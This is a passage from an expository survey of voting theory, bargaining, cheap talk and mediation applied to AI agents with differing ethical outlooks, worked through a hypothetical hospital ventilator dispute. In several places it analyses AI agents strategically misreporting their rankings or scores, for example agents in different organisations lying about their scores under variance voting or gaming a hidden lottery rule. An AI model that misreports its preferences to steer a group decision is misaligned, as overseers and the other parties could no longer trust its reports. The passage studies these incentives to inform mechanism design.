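Suppose the hospital uses the Borda count and breaks ties in favour of X. Honest ballots produce the three-way tie, so X wins, which is P's worst outcome. If P reports Z, Y, X, then Z, the lottery, rises to 4 points, X stays at 3 and Y falls to 2. P gets Z, which it values at 4, instead of X, which it values at 3. A different tie-break would only let another agent gain by misreporting. If ties went to Y, for example, E could get X by ranking it first.

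Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under almost every voting rule, an agent can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. Their theorem covers rules that pick exactly one winner from the agents' rankings, without using chance. If agents may submit any strict ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent always gets its favourite among the options that can win.

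With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. With three or more, the theorem shows only that some agent could gain by lying in some situation. The agent may not recognise the opportunity. P, for example, needed a good idea of how U and E would vote. Agents that discuss a dispute before voting are likely to reveal that information.

### Restricting the question

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both apply when agents can rank the options in any order. Voting rules can guarantee more when the options lie along a line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has one favourite point and moving further from it in either direction makes the outcome worse for that agent.

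Suppose the agents have to decide only what share of the ventilators to allocate by lottery. U wants 10 percent, P wants 30 percent and E wants 80 percent. The median rule picks the middle value, 30 percent. E cannot raise it by demanding 100 percent, because 30 percent would still be in the middle. Asking for less than 30 percent could only lower the result, which E would like even less. Similarly, U cannot lower the result by misstating its preference, and P already has its favourite, so the rule is strategy-proof. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median also avoids cycles. With an odd number of agents, it beats every other option in a majority vote.

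The original three ventilator rules do not fit on such a line, because no agent can rank the middle option last, and each rule is some agent's last choice (Z for U, X for P and Y for E). The hospital could ask the narrower question about the lottery share, but whoever chose that question would already have decided much of the dispute.

### Using chance

Another way to get honest reports is the random dictator rule, which adopts the first choice of a randomly chosen agent. Ecoffet and Lehman note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that it is the only rule using chance that satisfies Gibbard's 1977 axioms, which closely resemble Arrow's.

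They also describe two serious drawbacks. Suppose options A, B and C score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. Option B would almost completely satisfy both, but a random dictator never chooses it because it is neither theory's top option.

The other drawback is that repeated draws will eventually select a dangerous minority view. If a theory with 0.1 percent of the credence favours shutting down the internet forever, each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of choosing it at least once is about 63 percent. Making one draw for an agent's whole future policy would reduce the risk, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy agents and each deployment would have its own draw.

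### Schulze's method

Some rules keep majority voting but give up Arrow's independence condition. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Markus Schulze, 2018) describes one. To see how it resolves a cycle, suppose the ventilator agents represent groups of different sizes, so that U casts four votes, P three and E two. X now beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. The cycle remains, but the margins are now 3, 5 and 1.

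Schulze's method compares options by chains of victories as well as direct contests. In each chain, called a path, every option beats the next, and the path's strength is its smallest margin of victory. For each pair of options, the method finds the strongest path in each direction.

| Pair | Strongest path from the first option | Strongest path from the second option |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X → Y, strength 3 | Y → Z → X, strength 1 |
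| X and Z | X → Y → Z, strength 3 | Z → X, strength 1 |
| Y and Z | Y → Z, strength 5 | Z → X → Y, strength 1 |

X has the stronger path against both rivals, so it wins. Here the method in effect overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 5-to-4 vote for Z over X.

If the hospital withdrew Y, Z would win, even though no agent would change how it ranks X and Z. This violates Arrow's condition, because the group's choice between X and Z depends on Y, which loses either way. The method is also not strategy-proof. If P reports the ranking Z, Y, X, the lottery beats both other options by 5 to 4, and P again avoids its worst outcome.

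In exchange, Schulze's method is Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it elects any option that beats every other head to head, according to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). It is also one of very few methods that combine monotonicity with independence of clones, according to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024). Monotonicity means that an agent cannot make an option lose by ranking it higher. Independence of clones means that adding near-copies of an option does not change which group of similar options wins.

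Protection against clones matters when language models can write new proposals very easily. The Borda count doesn't provide it. If someone adds a near-copy of the lottery (Z) to the original ventilator dispute, and every agent ranks the copy just below Z, the three-way tie disappears and Z wins with 6 points, ahead of Y with 5 and X with 4.

### A parliament of moral theories

A majority can leave everyone else with no influence. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have tried to avoid this by combining voting with bargaining. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed an imaginary parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain over issues and then vote. Bostrom suggested that if someone had 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in utilitarianism, the parliament would mostly serve that person's own interests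 but might also give some of their income to research on existential risks.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord developed the proposal and favoured proportional chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on different issues, suggest new options or agree to support a compromise.

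Suppose theory S has 70 of the 100 delegates and theory T has 30. Option A is worth 10 to S and 0 to T, option B is worth 0 to S and 10 to T, and option C is worth 6 to each. Under majority rule, A wins. Under proportional chances, if every delegate voted for their favourite, the expected score would be 7 for S and 3 for T. Both would do better if T's 30 delegates and 40 of S's delegates voted for C. A would then have a 30 percent chance and C a 70 percent chance, raising the expected score to 7.2 for S and 4.2 for T.

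Following Bostrom's original proposal, Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, while the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, which here is C. This removes the risk of choosing something that almost nobody supports, but it works only while the delegates don't know the real rule. If S's delegates knew it, they would use their majority to pass A. Philosophers can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find out, but Newberry and Ord accept that real legislators would. AI agents that vote repeatedly might also work it out, so a designer would probably have to hold a real lottery to preserve their incentive to compromise.

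If the scores were comparable, a credence-weighted sum would choose A, with 7 points against 6 for C. Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises, and that some versions could choose compromises that no weighted sum would select, such as an option worth only 4 to each theory. But delegates who care about expected scores would not agree to that option under proportional chances, because however the seats are divided, at least one side can expect 5 or more from a plain lottery between A and B.

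The rules fix the number of delegates and the method of voting, but not how the bargaining ends. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that recommends pork pie, 30 percent in one that recommends linguine with clams, 10 percent in one that recommends lentil curry, and 20 percent in one that forbids only pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry because no delegates strongly object to it. Their judgement about these imaginary negotiators is plausible, but they acknowledge that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

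With equal numbers of delegates, the three ventilator agents would again get the equal-weight random dictator. They cannot jointly improve on it by bargaining over X, Y and Z, and no two of them could both gain by moving their votes, so they would need a new option to do better.

Newberry and Ord consider cycles a major theoretical defect of the parliament, and their example has the same rankings as the ventilator dispute. Under the parliament, as under Nash's rule, settling decisions one at a time can leave every theory worse off than settling them together.

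### Voting inside a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman used voting between moral theories to train a single AI agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Each theory has its own reward function, and the designer assigns it a credence.

The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a separate neural network and the same budget of influence for each episode. At every step, each network can cast votes of any size for or against each available action. The system multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence, carries out the action with the highest total and reduces each network's budget according to the votes it cast. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and not after the Nash bargaining product. The starting budget, the deductions and the counting method are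 fixed, while training determines how each network votes.

A theory can't gain influence by splitting in two if its votes are multiplied by credence, but it can if likelier theories get larger budgets instead. Suppose a theory can buy votes equal to the square root of its budget. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism casts about 0.77 votes and wins against 0.63 for deontology, a duty-based theory. If deontology splits into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, they cast about 0.89 votes between them and win, although neither theory's preferences have changed.

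Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit between 1 and 10 people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only the people the agent harms by acting. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were at risk, because each episode contained only one decision and neither network had a reason to save any of its voting budget. When each episode contained two dilemmas and the networks had no information about the stakes of the second, they used less of their budget on the first if it involved few people.

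In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Pushing scored −1 under the utilitarian theory and −4 under the deontological theory, while diverting scored −2 and −1. Doing nothing scored minus the number of people on the track under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. Diverting was not the best option under either theory when more than one person was at risk, and apart from minor artefacts Nash voting never chose it. Nash voting did occasionally choose it after the researchers trained each network without information about which theory it would face, so tactical voting was at least part of why it had not done so before.

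The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each theory's expected scores. It divides the scores by their typical spread, so larger numbers don't give a theory more influence. The agent chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and became more willing to divert the trolley as the number of people at risk rose. Variance voting also satisfies the Pareto condition. However, it requires the designer to be able to read the scores inside the system. Agents from different organisations would have to report their own scores, and could lie about them.

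As Arrow's theorem would suggest, variance voting violates independence. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. It was never the best option under either theory, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 score greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the other differences between them count for less. A simplified calculation treats the dilemma as one choice, with the number of people at risk drawn evenly from 1 to 10. In that calculation, with five people at risk, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 57 percent. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 89 percent.

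The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not the Pareto condition. They ran each variant only once and found Nash voting hard to train stably. The experiments therefore show how each rule can fail, but give little indication of how often it would fail in a realistic setting.

### Guarantees for statements that a model writes

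All these rules need a list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options and a fixed procedure to select a slate, a short list of statements meant to represent the range of opinion in a group.

They call their standard balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, the slate meets the standard if each statement can be matched to 20 people so that no group of 20 or more shares a complaint. A group shares a complaint if all its members rate some alternative statement at or above a certain level and rate their own matched statements below that level. The alternative can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

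The procedure uses two kinds of query to the model. A discriminative query asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query asks for the best statement for part of a group, for example the one whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure obtains such a statement, adds it to the slate, and removes the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

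The central theorem states that this procedure always achieves balanced justified representation if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly and can process everyone's views at once. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of people and statements, so the calculation stays manageable for large groups.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people all rate some alternative at 5 or more but rate their matched statements below 5. Just before the procedure removed the first of them, all 20 were still present, so the model could have found a statement that at least 20 people rated at 5 or more. A perfect model would have returned a statement at least that good, and everyone removed with it would have rated it at 5 or more. This contradicts the assumption that the first of the 20 rated their statement below 5.

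A slate can contain conflicting statements, so it can describe a disagreement without settling it. If the slate has room for only one statement, the procedure picks the one with the highest minimum rating, as the egalitarian solution does. On the ventilator table that would be the lottery. The standard also compares different people's ratings with the same level, so it needs a common scale. Avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of voting with rankings.

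Another difficulty is that models can read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues proved that with 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. With more statements this limit is lower, but if each query covers an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed may still grow exponentially with the population. These results depend on contrived patterns of opinion. If the complexity of opinions is limited, random samples can achieve representation with high probability, and the sample size needed does not depend on population size.

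Fish and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer the queries, using 100 US residents' views on abortion. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. For random groups of four people, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum rating than any of the four people's own statements 79 percent of the time, but the model also predicted the ratings used in this comparison.

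They then asked 100 other US residents to rate the resulting slate of five statements, and matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings. The figure was 78 for a simpler slate, which GPT-4o wrote in one step after reading everyone's answers. The researchers matched people to that slate in the same way, which favored both slates. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the main slate and nine for the simpler one, well short of the 20 needed for a violation. But this check considered only the statements on the other slate, whereas the theorem covers every possible statement.

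Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the theorem to models that make mistakes. Suppose no predicted rating is wrong by more than 1 point, and each generated statement has at least 80 percent of the support the best possible statement would have. With 100 people and five statements of equal length, their procedure then rules out complaints by groups of 25 or more whose matched statements all fall more than 2 points below the level the alternative reaches. They also proved that no procedure can guarantee a gap smaller than twice the maximum prediction error.

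That maximum is much harder to establish than an average error of 0.93. If errors of 3 points were possible on a scale from 0 to 6, the guarantee would not rule anything out.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4o on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving a city in Kentucky. Between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements they sampled exposed a violation of the exact standard, depending on the dataset. Four simpler methods had higher rates on every dataset, ranging from 13 to 68 percent. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for this test, so the results do not show how well the people themselves would have felt represented.

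For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend checking the slate with a vote. Participants would rate both the generated statements and one another's, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements showed that it violated the standard. If one did, the organisers could choose a slate that met the standard for the statements people had voted on. That narrower guarantee would hold even if the model's answers were completely wrong.

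## What theory says about open talk and about mediators

A bargaining formula or a vote can only select from the options it is given. Suppose the three ventilator agents talk first and come up with a new rule: save the most lives, but reserve some places for the worst-off patients and hold a lottery between close cases. Call this rule W (unrelated to the extreme rule W in the section on bargaining). U, P and E score it 8, 6 and 7.

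W is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the original rules by two votes to one. P and E prefer it to X, U and E prefer it to Y, and U and P prefer it to Z. These majorities mean the cycle among the original rules no longer matters. The product of the gains is 336 for W and 180 for X, so Nash's rule also selects W, as do the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution and the plain sum. Every agent does better under W than under the best random draw between the original rules, which gave expected gains of 7.0, 5.0 and 6.1.

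Conversation doesn't guarantee that the agents will find such an option, or that one exists. Even if they find one, they still need a way to adopt it, and the earlier incentive problems apply to that step too. For example, under Nash's rule, U could report W as worth only 4. The product for W would then fall to 168, so X would win and U would get 10 instead of 8.

### Whether discussion prevents voting cycles

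Talk may also change how the agents rank existing options. Some political theorists hoped that discussion would produce unanimity and make voting unnecessary. List considers this unrealistic in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017), since very few organisations decide by pure consensus. John Dryzek and List made the more modest claim in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that deliberation can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results.

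The main condition they had in mind is that preferences are single-peaked along one line, which rules out majority cycles. People who still disagree about the best option might come to agree on what they disagree about, which List calls a meta-agreement. In a debate about power stations, for example, they might realise that the choice is a trade-off between cost and the environment. They would then agree that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Each person would pick a favourite and rank the other options by their distance from it.

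List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this on 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated discussion and then answers the same questions again. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line rose by an average of 10 percentage points.

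Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, so the rise did not come from people converging on the same answer. The rise was larger among participants who knew more about the issue afterwards (15 points, against 5 for the rest), which suggests that learning contributed to it.

However, the effect depended on the issue. It averaged 14 points on little-discussed questions, such as how Texas utilities should meet electricity demand, and was about zero on three prominent ones, including the future of the British monarchy. Agents built to represent an ethical outlook are probably more like people with settled views on the monarchy than people thinking about electricity supply for the first time.

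On this measure the original ventilator dispute scores two thirds, the lowest possible value for three options when nobody is indifferent. Only one agent would have to change its ranking to make the preferences single-peaked, but which one depends on the option the agents place in the middle of the line.

| Middle option | Agent that must change | Its new ranking | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|
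| X: most lives | P | Y, X, Z | X |
| Y: worst-off first | E | Z, Y, X | Y |
| Z: lottery | U | X, Z, Y | Z |

Suppose the agents agree that the issue is how a patient's chance of survival should affect access to a ventilator. X favours patients with good prospects, Y often favours patients with poor ones, and Z, the lottery, ignores prospects. This puts Z in the middle, so U, which ranked Z last, has to change its ranking, and Z wins. In every row, the middle option wins and the agent that originally ranked it last changes its ranking. Agreeing on the dimension therefore settles the dispute, and an agent that understood this would resist any framing that put its last choice in the middle.

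*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) describes two counterexamples from the economist Jonathan Aldred. People may agree that the issue is hair colour, but colours have no natural order. Or they may agree that it is hair length, which has one, but someone may like both very long and very short hair and dislike anything in between.

Ottonelli and Porello accept that a full meta-agreement would prevent cycles, but argue that it demands far more than its supporters suppose. If everyone agreed only that productivity mattered, they would all rank the most productive option first and have nothing left to disagree about. To disagree along one line, they have to agree on two values, such as productivity and fairness, and treat them as exact opposites, so that a more productive option is always less fair. They also have to agree on what each option would do. The ventilator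 agents have three values, none of which is the exact opposite of another.

In reply to the general worry, List points to weaker conditions that also prevent cycles. Amartya Sen's condition, for example, requires that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. The ventilator dispute fails this condition too, because each of the original rules comes first, second and third once.

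Discussion can also make matters worse. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which rational deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences, rather than remove them, when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

Cycles may be rare anyway. If three agents ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce one. List points out that if all rankings are equally likely, the risk grows with the number of voters, but that slight departures from this can bring it close to zero in a large electorate. Other departures don't, though he considers them more contrived. These results give little reason to expect cycles to be rare when a designer has deliberately chosen a few agents with opposed values.

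List also proved an impossibility theorem about deliberation. It treats a discussion as a function that turns the participants' original rankings into new ones. The function must accept any set of rankings, return complete and consistent ones, preserve unanimous agreement and sometimes take each participant's original ranking into account. The new rankings of any two options must also depend only on how people originally ranked those two. With three or more options, the only function that meets all these conditions leaves everyone's ranking unchanged. List considers the last condition too restrictive, because what someone learns about a third option can reasonably affect how they compare the other two. But the condition prevents strategic misrepresentation, which participants might otherwise use to steer the discussion.

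### How much agents can believe each other

Misrepresentation is not a problem when the speakers want the same thing. List describes a jury of twelve that can convict only if everyone votes guilty. Each juror has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time. Every juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99 percent.

Suppose one juror's evidence points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they vote honestly, eleven pieces of evidence point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt is now about 99.98 percent, so she should vote guilty despite her own evidence. If the jurors talk before voting, they can pool what they know. None of them gains by lying, because they all apply the same standard.

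Talk conveys less information when the parties' interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something relevant and a receiver who has to act. The sender uses free, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk.

Suppose U must decide what share of the ventilators to reserve for the worst-off patients, and only P has studied the patients' records. U's ideal share is the one it would choose if it knew what P knows. Until P speaks, U considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely to be that ideal. P's ideal is always 10 percentage points higher than U's, and each agent wants the result as close as possible to its own ideal.

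If U took P's reports at face value, P would add 10 points to each one. U would expect this and subtract 10, so P would exaggerate further. In equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, P can credibly report only whether the right share for U is below or above 30 percent. U then picks the middle of that range, 15 or 65 percent. If the right share is exactly 30, P wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 P prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

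The number of different messages that P can credibly send falls quickly as the gap between their ideals grows.

| How much more P wants than U | Most messages P can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so U learns nothing |

These are upper limits. Another equilibrium always exists in which P's words carry no information and U ignores them, so cheap talk cannot guarantee that anyone learns anything. In Crawford and Sobel's general theorem, equilibrium messages divide the possible facts into ranges in this way. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

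A designer can get more information from P by asking for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom pioneered these models in 1981. If P must either show genuine patient records or stay silent, U can treat silence as a sign that the records justify no reserved places. P then does better by showing the records whenever they justify at least one place.

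Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied an intermediate case, in which the sender can use both cheap messages and messages that carry a penalty for lying. Training an AI agent to be honest is rather like adding such a penalty. An honest P could tell U the exact share, which the cheap-talk model rules out. But U would be relying on P's training, and the rules of the conversation would not protect U if that training failed.

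### What any conversation can achieve

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that agents can reach in equilibrium through some system of communication is also one they can reach through a mediator. The agents report only their private information to the mediator, and the mediator tells each agent only what to do. Theorists therefore do not have to study every possible conversation separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain that economists developed the idea during the 1970s and that Roger Myerson gave it its most general form in 1982.

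1. Take any conversation, whatever its rules, and an equilibrium of it. Each agent has a plan for what to say and do, depending on its private scores, and cannot gain by changing only its own plan.
2. Give the plans to a mediator that commits to following them.
3. Each agent privately reports its scores to the mediator.
4. The mediator simulates the whole conversation, using the plan that goes with each agent's reported scores, and tells each agent what to do at the end.
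5. If P reports false scores, the mediator simulates P as though they were true. But P could have pretended to have those scores in the real conversation, and step 1 implies that it would not have gained. The same reasoning applies if P disobeys the mediator.

Honesty and obedience are therefore an equilibrium, and they produce the same result as the original conversation. So if no mediator can achieve an outcome with honest reports, no conversation can achieve it either.

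Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite applied this reasoning to trade in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values the item more. A mediator can remove the buyer's reason to lie by charging it the seller's reported value, which the buyer's own report cannot affect. The mediator can do the same for the seller by paying it the buyer's reported value. If the buyer's value is 70 and the seller's is 50, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 70, so someone else has to contribute 20.

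Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the traders' values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no procedure that both traders are willing to join and that needs no outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile trade in equilibrium. In the example, the best procedure without a subsidy produces a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It captures 84 percent of the possible gains on average but misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades.

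Because of the revelation principle, this limit also applies to free-form haggling between self-interested negotiators, however skilled they are. The ventilator agents are not trading for money, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting is more relevant to them. A similar simulation argument extends the theorem to conversation. If the agents may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order and chance plays no part, no conversation can give every agent a way of talking that is best whatever the others do, unless one agent dictates the outcome.

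### Where open-ended values strain the principle

To simulate the conversation, the mediator needs to know in advance what preferences the agents might have. The ventilator agents had no scores for W before their discussion because nobody had thought of it, so a mediator that asked only about X, Y and Z could never have chosen it. In theory the mediator could ask about every conceivable rule for allocating ventilators, but no agent could answer that many questions. The principle also assumes that the agents' values are fixed. In the model, new facts can change what P expects from a rule, but a moral argument can't change what P cares about.

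The agents also have to trust the mediator. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the mediator is indifferent between outcomes, so it can commit to any rule. A language model acting as mediator may have an ethical outlook from its training, and its operator may have a stake in the result. The hospital could avoid some of these problems by using a simple program that the agents can inspect, though the program could handle only the kinds of report it was built for.

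An agent may also be unable to turn its principles into scores for the mediator, or may fear that the mediator will leak them. Step 5 assumes that lying to the mediator is no easier than pretending in the conversation. But an agent might find it easy to enter one false number and hard to defend a false position through an hour of questions. In that case, a conversation could achieve something that the mediator could not.

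The principle can fail in disputes that unfold over time. Sugaya and Wolitzky show this for games with several stages where agents have both private information and hidden actions, under a stricter kind of equilibrium that requires sensible behaviour even after someone departs from the plan. In their example, the mediator needs an extra message that lets it, in effect, promise a player to ignore whatever they report later, so that the player has no reason to hide a mistake.

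The principle holds under this stricter standard if agents have private information but take no hidden actions. This is the case in a hospital where software automatically applies the chosen rule. But if P operates the ventilators for months and nobody can check what it does, the simple mediator may not be enough.

Several organisations might also run rival procedures for the same agents. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) found that these organisations can support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot if they privately tell different agents different things about how their procedures work.

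### What different mediators can guarantee

Real mediators differ in how much power they have, and this affects what they can promise.

| Mediator | Power | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Runs the discussion | Everyone gets a turn and the talks end on time |
| Drafter | Proposes options that the agents may reject | No agent whose consent is required ends up with a deal it considers worse than the fallback |
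| Delegate | Acts for agents that choose to hand over their decision | Cooperation is stable, in some games |
| Arbitrator | Imposes an outcome | There is always a decision, with the properties of the arbitrator's rule |

A facilitator can influence the result without proposing anything, by deciding who talks to whom. List describes a model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins in which there is a correct ranking of the options, everyone speaks sincerely, and people can persuade only those whose rankings are close enough to their own. Discussion followed by a vote can find the correct option if participants are open enough to persuasion, the order of conversations is carefully designed, and the voting rule is suitable. Agents with different ethics may not accept that a correct ranking exists, and without one the model gives no reason to prefer one order of conversations over another.

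In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon describe a mediator that drafts compromises. Each agent starts as a coalition of one and has an ideal text, which the model represents as a point in space. The mediator repeatedly selects two coalitions and proposes a text between their current positions, closer to the larger coalition's. In the simplest version, an agent accepts if the proposal is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

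Suppose the agents are deciding what share of the ventilators to allocate by lottery. As in the section on voting, U wants 10 percent, P wants 30 and E wants 80, and the current share is 50. If the mediator suggests that U and P form a coalition at 20 percent, both accept because they prefer it to the current share, and the process stops with two of the three agents in agreement. But E ends up 60 points from its ideal instead of 30. The hospital would have to require unanimity to protect E as well, and the talks might then fail.

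The mediator in this model also has to know everyone's ideal point. To find compromises between actual texts, Briman and colleagues convert sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare the distances between them. Two allocation rules may have very similar wording and still differ on the point that matters most to an agent, so a short distance is not a reliable sign of moral agreement.

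A delegate mediator can help when agents would all gain from cooperating but each is tempted to defect. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators, which act only for agents that choose to use them. Suppose U and P run separate wards, and each can share its spare ventilators or hoard them. If both share, each gets 3. If both hoard, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without a mediator, each agent does better by hoarding, no matter what the other does, so both hoard and each gets 1.

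Now suppose a mediator commits to sharing on behalf of both agents if both delegate their decision to it, and to hoarding for the one that delegates if only one does. When both delegate, each gets 3, and an agent that withdrew could get at most 1, so delegating is a mediated equilibrium. In this game, an agent never does worse by delegating than by acting for itself, whatever the other agent does.

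The mediator achieves this without fines or payments, and nobody has to use it. But it must be able to see who has delegated, carry out the actions itself and know enough about the payoffs to have the right rule. The ventilator dispute is a different problem because U, P and E disagree about which outcome is best, whereas here U and P both prefer sharing to mutual hoarding. Even if all three delegated, the mediator would still need a way to choose among their favourites.

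An arbitrator can settle that disagreement because it does not need the agents' consent to the result. If it calculates Nash's solution from accurate scores, the outcome has that solution's properties, but the agents still have the same reasons to misreport their scores. An arbitrator that uses its own judgement can guarantee a decision but not much about its quality. Arbitration is individually rational only if the arbitrator has to reject outcomes that leave an agent worse off than the fallback.

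### A mediator that works by argument

*Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm for two agents whose own negotiation has stalled because they lack some knowledge or resource. The algorithm combines drafting with structured argument and repeats the same steps each round.

1. Each agent may give the mediator new facts or offer new resources.
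2. The mediator adds these to what it already knows, resolves any contradictions and tries to construct a solution.
3. If it cannot find a solution and has learned nothing new in that round, mediation fails and the process stops.
4. If it finds a solution, it proposes it to both agents. If both accept, mediation succeeds.
5. If both reject the solution, the mediator records the rejection and their reasons, and starts another round.
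6. If only one agent rejects it, the agents negotiate directly over the proposal. If they agree on a modified version, mediation succeeds. Otherwise the mediator records why the negotiation failed and starts another round.

In the worked example, one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer and a screw. The other wants to hang a mirror and has a nail. As far as they know, each job requires a hammer and a nail, so both need the only nail. The mediator has a screwdriver and knows that a mirror can also be hung with a screw and a screwdriver.

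In the first round the agents state their goals, but the mediator cannot construct a solution because it does not know what they own. In the second round they tell it what they have. The mediator then proposes that the first agent give its screw to the second, which would use it with the mediator's screwdriver, and that the second give its nail to the first. Both agents accept and can then do their jobs.

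Here the mediator succeeds by adding an option, as W did in the ventilator dispute. Suppose U and P ask it to help with that dispute, and it first proposes X. U accepts, but P refuses because X does nothing for the sickest patients. The algorithm then has them negotiate over X directly, and they might agree to reserve some places. The algorithm fixes the order of events, but this step is open negotiation and isn't guaranteed to work.

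Mediation succeeds only if both agents accept the result, so neither expects to be worse off than without a deal. But the algorithm stops at the first solution they accept, which may not be Pareto efficient. The agents in the example also believe whatever the mediator tells them, so they could accept a bad deal if its information is wrong. In addition, the agents give up anything they do not need, and the mediator gives away its own resources freely.

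Trescak and colleagues assume that everyone uses terms the same way, and note that real negotiators may not. U and P would have to agree whether "worst-off" means the sickest patients or the youngest before the mediator could reason with the term.

The stopping rule relies on the agents running out of things to add. If there are finitely many facts, resources and possible solutions, and the mediator never repeats a proposal that the agents have rejected, the process must end. But a language model can nearly always produce another argument. If the mediator counted each one as new knowledge, the talks could go on forever. A designer would have to limit the number of rounds or define more strictly what counts as new.

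## Training agents to negotiate over value conflicts

Developers can also change how agents talk by training them on conversations and rewarding the ones that end well. Much recent work trains agents to negotiate prices. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), for example, rewards a seller more when it gets a better deal and penalises it when there is no deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, whose system appeared in the opening section, used moral dilemmas instead. Their experiment is the strongest evidence for learned negotiation between agents with different values.

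### Learning by arguing with a copy

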